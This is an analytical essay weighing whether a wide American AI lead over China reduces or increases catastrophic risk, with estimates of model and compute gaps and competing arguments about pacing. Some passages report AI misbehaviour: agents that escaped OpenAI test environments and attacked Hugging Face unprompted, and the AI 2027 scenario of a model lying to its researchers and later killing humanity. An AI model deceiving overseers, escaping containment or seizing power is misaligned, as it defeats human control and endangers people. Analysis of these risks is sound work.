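# Whether a Large US Lead over China in AI Reduces or Increases Catastrophic Risk

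## What a lead in AI is, and how large the American one is

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and the American systems are some months ahead. Even people who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether a much larger American lead would make the world safer. They disagree largely about how governments and companies would behave. Some expect the country in front (the leader) to use its spare time for safety work. Others expect the country behind (the follower) to race harder or even to attack. Some think an AI system that nobody controls is equally dangerous whichever country builds it. Others think the two governments will agree to limits with verification (ways for each side to check that the other complies) only while neither is far ahead.

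### Four senses of "lead"

A lead in AI is usually measured in time. An evaluator takes one of the best Chinese models, finds the first American model that did equally well on the same tests, and counts the months between the two releases. If a Chinese model released in June performs as well as an American one released the previous December, the lead is six months. The comparison is between frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

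Another measure is the ratio of the two countries' compute, which is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Most of it comes from specialised chips. A country with ten times the compute can train larger models and run more experiments. It can also run many more copies of the same model at once, so a lead in compute can matter even when the two countries' best models are equally good.

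Adoption is how widely businesses and public bodies use AI. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says American money goes mainly into the most advanced models and hardware, while Chinese policy favours cheap, "good enough" models used across the whole economy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, links China's freely downloadable models to its industrial strength. Low prices help Chinese models spread. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found them selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American models, according to the Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

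Military use is harder to observe. The think tank's analysts judged that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow response times had kept armed forces from deploying them widely. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, gives a more alarming account, describing the Chinese military buying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also predicts that a government could field a new capability within weeks. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter limits on them, so its forecasts call for some caution.

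A country can lead in one of these senses and trail in another. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. Yet China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). If economic weight comes from machines at work in factories, a widely used second-best model could matter more than the best model used narrowly. Anthropic ranks model capability as the most important front but concedes that faster adoption could outweigh a deficit in it.

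### Four kinds of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass death, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm, whether from AI itself, its misuse or conflict over it. A wider lead could raise some of these risks and lower others.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop or reverse. It would follow from a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The economics newsletter Noahpinion cites the swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, as a sign that AI can already endanger organisations and may soon endanger society. The lead in months matters most for this danger because it limits how long the most advanced developers could hold back before a rival passed them.

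Misuse by third parties means misuse by terrorists, criminals and small states that get hold of a capable model. This risk depends largely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. The best of these are Chinese, so the relevant gap is between the strongest closed models and the strongest downloadable ones, and its length is roughly the warning time that defenders get. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the view of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, that defenders have only a short window before today's best hacking capabilities circulate without the safeguards that closed models carry. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in April that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away.

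The United States and China could go to war because one side fears what the other is about to gain. Noahpinion describes a scenario in which the owner of the best model can break into any system that a weaker model defends. The weaker side could then neither protect its banks nor hack back, and it would have no proportionate reply, because nobody would launch nuclear weapons over erased brokerage accounts. Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's ability to retaliate, and a large, sustained lead in hacking might remove the weaker side's ability to do so. It is uncertain whether the best model could always break in, because the same models also find and repair flaws and could end up favouring the defence.

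The last danger is that the winner could hold unchecked power. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always needed human enforcers, who are limited in number, and that capable AI could replace them. The company has the Chinese Communist Party in mind, but AI could replace enforcers in any country. A large American lead would give Americans the same power, subject to whatever restraints American law and politics still imposed.

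### The gap between models

The longest series of measurements comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. In data that run to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The underlying scores are noisy enough that the uncertainty ranges for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145, overlap. As an indirect measure for 2026, Epoch AI found in the spring that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

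The US government estimates a somewhat longer lead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Its next full evaluation was of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall capabilities, a lag of six months, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February in hacking, a lag of four months.

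Estimates of the American lead diverged after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that it had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month gap, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind and most likely six. He expected it to do worse in practical work than its test scores suggested. He also noted that AI now advances faster, so a six-month gap contains more progress than it used to.

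Government testers reached a conclusion closer to Mowshowitz's, though they examined only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in a browser engine, it never built an attack that let it run code of its choosing, while the best models did so for about 20 of them. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A model well behind the frontier may still be good enough for a criminal to use against a small, badly defended target.

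The American lead looks different when measured in percentages instead of months, and the published percentages evidently do not all measure the same thing. Stanford's researchers wrote that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", in passages quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). As of March 2026, the best American model led by 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts measured a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% as the lowest gap on record, although Stanford had published a lower figure in April.

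A percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how close the top scores are to the test's maximum. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models, in per cent, show how much the result can depend on the choice of test. Anthropic released the Mythos Preview model in April, only to selected partners.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
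| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in public software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All three models score near the maximum in school mathematics, so they look equal there. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train for it, the Chinese model scores about half as high as the American ones. Z.ai rated its own GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Dangerous capabilities are more likely to resemble the hard tasks at the bottom of the table than the easy ones at the top, which is a reason to give the estimates in months more weight than the percentages.

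Most of those estimates fall between four and eight months, though the Center for a New American Security gave a wider range of 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu. The lead may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported at the end of November that it could reach nine months as American restrictions took effect. A "large" lead would be much longer than today's. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, or about two to four times a present lead of six months.

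### The gap in compute

The American advantage is much wider in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as its American counterpart Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. One cause is that Chinese firms cannot yet make large quantities of the fast memory AI chips need. Epoch AI put Nvidia's usable supply of this memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028, a wider gap than Anthropic's cited figures imply. Unstable and poorly documented programming tools also hold Chinese chips back, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that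 Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips whenever they can get them.

A comparison of Huawei with Nvidia overstates the difference between the two countries' developers in one way, because Chinese companies also train on American chips, some of them smuggled and some rented in data centres abroad. It understates the difference in another, because American developers have chips from Google and Amazon as well as from Nvidia. One study that Anthropic cites compares the countries as a whole and estimates an American advantage of about 11 to 1, assuming that Washington tightens its export controls, the rules that limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Looser rules would shrink that advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold to China in 2026, would provide more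 computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

There is a similar disparity between individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, which holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity. The comparison is relevant to how large a training run each country could conduct at one site, but it is a poor guide to national totals because a country can spread its chips over many sites.

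### Why a large compute gap gives a small model gap

A large gap in compute can amount to a short delay, partly because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, and developers keep multiplying the compute they use. If both countries multiply their training compute by *g* every year and nothing else affects the quality of a model, a follower with 1/*R* of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after ln *R* / ln *g* years. With *g* = 4, a value chosen only for illustration, an 11-fold deficit becomes a delay of about 21 months.

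The measured gap is shorter still, because quality depends on more than compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a developer with few chips can use them better, and gives the example of DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. In a more extreme case from Epoch's data, Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took an estimated 120 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which appeared four months later and scored only two points lower on the Capabilities Index. However, Grok 4 used a lot of compute for what it could do, since GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth as much, and Epoch labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

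Chinese developers also copy from stronger models through distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs to gain much of its ability cheaply. A country's total compute also goes into much more than training its best model. Companies use a great deal of it to serve customers and run experiments, so a shortage can mean fewer users and fewer experiments well before it affects the best model's test scores.

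This arrangement may not last. Anthropic argues that better methods come from experiments, which require compute, so an advantage in chips also becomes an advantage in methods. The effect would be strongest under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because the country with more compute could run more of these AI researchers. It is uncertain how close this is. JS Denain, who leads the insights team at Epoch AI, told the researcher Nathan Lambert in September that the measurements OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

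### What laboratories hold back

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, but companies use their best systems internally before releasing them. Noahpinion traces the history of Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic finished training it in January 2026, began using it internally in February and, because of its hacking abilities, gave outsiders access only in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months later. It reported that the model slightly beat a later version of Mythos, Mythos 5, at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but was far behind at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). The gap is four months if counted from the release of Mythos Preview and seven if counted from the end of training. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic had better models in house.

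Chinese companies presumably hold models back too, but for less time, because a follower gains attention by releasing quickly and Z.ai probably had fewer worries about hacking. The true gap is therefore probably a few months longer than the public one, though outsiders have no good way to check. Chinese companies may now be waiting longer, since Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves. Denain doubted that the American laboratories were seeing anything internally that would justify much more alarm than the public evidence does.

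Even a perfect measurement of the gap would apply only while American companies develop AI as fast as they can. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, published on 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that the important question for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If the homegrown part is large, Chinese developers would keep advancing during an American slowdown and soon close a six-month lead. The lead would last longer if most of their progress depends on the United States, because slower American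 progress would give them less to draw on.

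## The case that a wide lead buys time for safety

People who want a wide American lead on safety grounds argue that it would give developers time to make dangerous systems safe. AI developers may one day be close to building a system that could cause a catastrophe without yet knowing how to make it safe. If a rival were a few weeks behind, a company would probably carry on, because waiting would let the rival build the same system first. With a two-year lead, it could stop, do the safety work and still finish first.

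Anthropic made the argument in its May 2026 paper. It says that if Chinese companies are level with American ones or just behind them, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and skip prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With an American lead of 12 to 24 months, China would not match an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic calls this interval "breathing room".

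Anthropic mostly has in mind time for democracies to write the rules and norms for AI, which is not quite the same as time for alignment research. In its favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028. A country that slowed down for safety would see its lead shrink, so Anthropic is describing a lead that the United States has kept and might or might not later use for safety.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. If so, it matters who builds the first dangerous system. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are more relevant to misuse than to loss of control, because a model that refuses harmful requests can still pursue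 aims its developers never intended.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned the general argument into a proposal to slow down now. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. His second is that the swarm in the Hugging Face attack went after targets nobody had asked it to attack. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

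Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not deceive, cheat or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers, but today's models can. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

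Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down on their own only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Stefan Bauschard, 2026), a critical reply. If democracies slowed by more, those projects could move in front of them. The projects would then run the alignment risks that Amodei thinks American companies are guarding against and, if they escaped those, could dominate democracies militarily. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, he agreed with opponents of American AI laws that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed itself down.

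Under this rule, the present lead of roughly four to eight months is too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. The lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's paper would be just long enough.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any human, within months. During that time, developers might have to wait half a year for better evidence of safety, or move a large fraction of their compute from making models more capable to aligning them. He argued that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for either, while a two-year lead would let it give up part of its advantage for safety and still stay ahead.

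Aschenbrenner considered the lead the main hope, and perhaps the only one, because he did not expect a treaty to hold. If a few months' advantage could be decisive, a country could gain more by secretly breaking a treaty than by keeping it. He also thought American companies were about to lose their advantage through poor security. A country that stole a model able to do AI research could start its own cycle of self-improvement, and it could finish first if it was less cautious than the United States.

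*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) develops similar ideas in a month-by-month scenario, written after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and stays a few months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its researchers then find that their best model has lied to them about research that could have exposed its hidden aims. They can carry on or go back to a weaker model that they understand better.

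*AI 2027* has two endings from this point. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues developing its AI, and the government deploys the company's systems throughout the military. The AI persuades people to build enough robots that it no longer needs humans, then kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States merges its leading projects and brings in outside researchers. The combined project switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, catches misalignment as it appears and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys its overseers. China's AI is misaligned, but it is weaker and accepts a deal.

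Both endings of AI 2027 start with the same lead. China is only a few months behind when OpenBrain chooses whether to slow down, and that choice determines whether humanity survives. AI 2027 concludes that a small lead puts pressure on decision-makers to ignore warning signs, but this is a claim about how likely each choice is, which a scenario cannot test. The scenario does show how a short lead might be enough if the leader can extend it in an emergency. One contingency plan in the story would give OpenBrain the data centres of its American competitors, raising its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

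In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research sorted scenarios by how much political will each would need. Plan A is a strong international agreement that largely ends the race and allows about ten years of slower development. In Plan B the US government makes lead time for American companies a top national security priority, which frees one to three years for work on misalignment. Plan C depends on the leading company alone, which has a lead of two to nine months over less careful developers and is willing to use much of it on safety. In Plan D the leading company is unwilling to do this, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can. Greenblatt expected the risk of an AI takeover to fall with each step from Plan D up to Plan A.

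A wider lead over China would help most in Plan B, because an agreement supplies the time in Plan A, and in Plan C the nearest careless rival may well be American. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it, about as close as the Chinese. A company that is two years ahead of China but one month ahead of an American competitor has only one month to spare, unless that competitor slows down too. Amodei's proposal therefore includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, though he notes that some forms of it are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

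### The arithmetic of spending a lead

A leading country can use its lead to slow down while the follower catches up. Suppose that both countries advance at a steady pace and that the follower is six months behind. If the leader would otherwise reach a dangerous capability in January, the follower would reach it in July. The leader can therefore delay the capability by six months, the length of its lead, without letting the follower get there first.

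A leader can slow down instead of stopping completely. If it has a six-month lead and runs at half speed for a year, it makes six months' worth of progress while the follower makes twelve and catches up. This uses up the same lead and gains the same time as a full stop for six months. Either way, a leader that uses all six months before one dangerous capability has none left for the next. It would also be wise to keep some of the lead in reserve, since published estimates of its present size differ by several months.

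A lead of length *L* can give the leader more time than *L* if the follower depends on copying the leader. Let *f* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. If the leader stops and the copying stops with it, the follower continues at 1 − *f* of its former speed and takes *L*/(1 − *f*) to catch up. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader 12 months when *f* is one half and 24 months when *f* is three quarters.

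That formula overstates the delay, because the follower can keep learning from the leader's existing models until it catches up, even after the leader stops making new ones. If the speed of copying instead falls in proportion to the remaining gap, the delay is (*L*/*f*) × ln(1/(1 − *f*)). With *L* at six months and *f* at one half, this comes to 8.3 months instead of 12, so the follower's dependence adds only 2.3 months to the six-month lead instead of 6.

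The leader does better if it cuts off copying first and slows down later. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, and the leader blocks all of it while still advancing at full speed, the gap grows by half a month's progress every month. After a year, a six-month lead has become a 12-month lead. If the leader then stops, the follower, still at half speed, needs 24 months to catch up. This is the best arithmetical argument for Anthropic's recommendation to tighten export controls and stop distillation in order to slow down more safely afterwards. However, it requires the leader not to slow down for a year, and Amodei thinks that today's models are already advancing too fast.

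Nobody knows the value of *f*, which corresponds to the part of Chinese capability that tilmanr and Schaeffer trace to the United States. *America First*, a newsletter essay, proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, coordination among American companies might work nearly as well as a global agreement, and much faster. The essay calls the idea speculative, and also suggests that companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal work as much. Slower releases would protect the lead by giving foreign developers less to copy, but they would do less for safety, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from OpenAI's own test environments.

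Faster research has the opposite effect to copying. *AI 2027* measures it with a "progress multiplier". If a company's multiplier is 10, its AI systems let it make ten weeks' worth of progress on algorithms in one week. *AI 2027* estimates that algorithms account for about half of AI progress and growing compute for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times as fast. At that speed, a follower crosses a gap of six months' ordinary progress in about 1.2 months.

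This loss of time depends on when the follower's research speeds up. If the follower only repeats the leader's path six months later, its research also speeds up six months later, and the delay stays at six months. If the follower obtains AI researchers while the gap is still its ordinary size, for example by stealing the leader's model, the delay shrinks to 1.2 months. The table gives the delay for three gap sizes, including both ends of Anthropic's range.

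| Gap, in months of ordinary progress | No copying | Half of follower's progress copied, copying ends at once | Half copied, existing models still available | No copying, follower five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 24 | 48 | 33.3 | 4.8 |

The time a lead gives for safety work depends as much on the assumptions about copying and research speed as on the size of the gap. Even a 24-month gap gives less than five months if the follower's research has become five times as fast.

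A lead gives the leader more time when its research has accelerated more than the follower's. By August 2027 in the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, with a research multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. A multiplier of 25 makes overall progress about 13 times as fast, so two months at that speed would amount to 26 months of ordinary progress. DeepCent, at five times ordinary speed, would need about five months to cover it. That is an upper limit, because OpenBrain was slower at the start of those two months. But a two-month lead can still let the leader pause for more than two months before the follower catches up.

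These calculations all treat the follower's effort as fixed, but in formal models of races, each side chooses its speed in response to the other.

### How much time the safety work needs

Amodei's year or two and Aschenbrenner's six months are guesses about how long it takes to solve problems that researchers do not yet fully understand. Others who worry about the same problems think both figures are much too low. Eli Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He does not expect developers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even if AI systems speed up the research.

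So the two men recommend different things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, and wants development to go just slowly enough to be safe. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless. In that case he too would rely on a lead, going as slowly as possible without losing the race while looking for ways to slow China down.

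The value of a wider lead depends heavily on how long the essential safety work takes. If it takes a few weeks, the present lead is long enough. If it takes a year or two, extending the lead from six months to two years could determine whether anyone finishes the work before the dangerous system exists. If it takes ten years, no lead that anyone expects would be enough. The argument for widening the lead is therefore strongest for people who share Amodei's estimate. It still has some force for pessimists if risk falls gradually with time, because an extra year would then help even if it didn't solve the whole problem.

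Safety research might also get faster. If AI systems can do alignment research, a month of delay late in AI development could contain far more useful work than a month today, so even a short lead could be long enough. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depends on this. But people would have to trust research done by AI systems whose honesty is in doubt, and in the same scenario OpenBrain's model lies about this kind of research.

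Amodei's latest proposals are specific enough to compare with the length of the US lead. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Lifland's group estimated the effect with a computer model, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The rule would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in force throughout. Delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research went on, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

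These are medians of very wide ranges. If they are about right, the United States could easily absorb the delay from the 14-day rule with a six-month lead, but the longer rule could use up most of that lead unless China slowed down as well. The estimates also give a reason not to judge a pause by its stated length, since a six-week delay in one activity can set the developer back by almost no time overall.

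### Compute as a reserve

Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is in compute, by a ratio of about nine to one, and that the lead should not be measured in months. Export controls and chip manufacturing protect that ratio, and the United States does not lose it by developing its best models more slowly.

Parrack argues that once AI systems do much of the research, a country can use compute to make it go faster. The returns diminish because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models. If an American company let a Chinese one catch up and then returned to full speed, it would gain 0.9 months of lead every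 month and rebuild a six-month lead in a little under seven months.

Parrack also considers what happens if the United States never regains its lead in models. Suppose it has nine units of compute to China's one, China puts half of its compute into research, and the United States matches that amount. The United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI systems and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack thinks the larger number of AI workers, including several defenders for each attacking system, would protect the United States even if its best model were no better than China's.

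The argument has some weak points. A single American laboratory has a much smaller advantage than the country as a whole, and Parrack himself considers what would happen if China pooled its compute while the United States could not. He also discusses the danger that export controls fail during a slowdown. Finally, extra compute does not protect against hacking methods that only the best model can find, and such methods may turn out to decide conflicts.

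Parrack disputes the assumption that deliberately slowing down means reaching advanced AI later. Real AI companies have already lost time to accidents. By his account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might prevent enough of these setbacks to avoid any overall delay. He also doubts that the United States has much of a lead to protect while other countries can copy or steal its models, and he sees a slowdown as a chance to improve security.

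If Parrack is right, the United States already has enough of a lead to slow down. Amodei seems to have moved some way towards this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's latest position as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he agrees. This argument still favours a large lead, but the lead is in chips and is already large.

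### Whether the decisive years are close

The case for a wide lead assumes a short period in which being ahead matters enormously. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's paper now says 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and says people have told him the whole time that such systems were two years away.

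Ding's second objection is that armed forces would take a long time to adopt AI after it is developed. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning that many industries can use it in many ways. Ding studied more than ten such technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He therefore rejects Anthropic's prediction that a government could field new military capabilities within weeks. The company cites the war in Ukraine, where development cycles have become very short, but Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there.

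Ding also doubts that China would put an equally good model to use faster than the United States. Chinese businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing, even though China has strong cloud companies. Bauschard similarly argues that a better model does not by itself give an army drones, since somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers.

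Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to have a major effect, export controls will have time to backfire by encouraging China to build its own chip industry. In a footnote, he says he is not convinced that a large American lead makes outcomes safer, and cites a formal model of AI races in support.

The usual reply to Ding is that recursive self-improvement would make AI unlike electricity, because AI could design better AI. Ding anticipates this and answers by citing an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. They had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. He asks how much longer such adjustments would take across a whole economy or army.

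The question is a good one for economies and armies, but less so for AI companies. Losing one day in five would slow work modestly, not turn months into decades. The first stages of recursive self-improvement would happen inside a few companies that already use their own systems for most things. A reader who admired Ding's book objected in a comment under the article that Ding had given this possibility only a sentence and had not taken seriously that AI might improve massively in a short time. Amodei reported in September that this had begun to happen across the industry, though JS Denain of Epoch AI did not find the published measurements persuasive.

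The record on timing is mixed. *AI 2027* has moved some of its dates back since publication, including a delay of a year and a half in its median forecast for AI that outperforms the best human programmers. That supports Ding's complaint about forecasts that keep slipping. But software companies can apparently adopt a new model for some purposes almost at once. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Ding draws a different lesson from the Firefox work, which he thinks also showed that many of the browser's systems were already fairly secure.

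Slow diffusion would matter much more for some dangers than for others. Economic and military power depend on factories, training and organisation, so Ding's history is a good guide to them. But loss of control could begin in a single data centre, and a criminal needs only one capable model. His objection therefore does little to show that developers don't need extra time for alignment. It is a stronger objection to Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. If a better model takes years to change the balance between armies, the United States could let China catch up, or even pull ahead for a few months, without facing military domination. It could then slow down for a year or two to work on safety with its current lead, although a Chinese company might build the dangerous system in the meantime.

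## The case that a wide lead provokes racing, attack or unchecked power

Critics of a wide lead focus on how China would react as the lead grew, while supporters focus mostly on what the United States could do with the extra time. A country that expects a rival to dominate it may race harder, take larger risks and steal more. It may also attack while an attack could still work. If it does neither, the leader could end up with nobody able to restrain it. These dangers have separate causes, so a person can believe in one and doubt the others.

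### Racing from behind

In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz examines the assumptions behind the claim that the United States should race to build an AI that gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world completely. The claim assumes that such an AI is possible, that American dominance would be good, that the United States could build the AI soon enough and that the attempt would still be worthwhile once other countries had reacted. Mateusz is not sure that China would race anyway, as people who favour racing usually argue, and points to the atomic bomb, which led the Soviet Union to build an arsenal of its own. An American project aimed at dominance might prompt the Chinese project that its supporters fear.

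Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share this worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Their three risks are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that humanity loses control of AI. They don't think it is obvious that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which is odd for a country in a race. But American leaders talk as though the race were on (in President Trump's words, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"), and China may come to feel that it has to join in. On this account, America's declared aim provokes China as much as the gap between the two countries' models does. A country could be far ahead without announcing that it means to dominate, though this might not reassure its rival.

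Fear of losing can also make a government accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They think officials in an AI race could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

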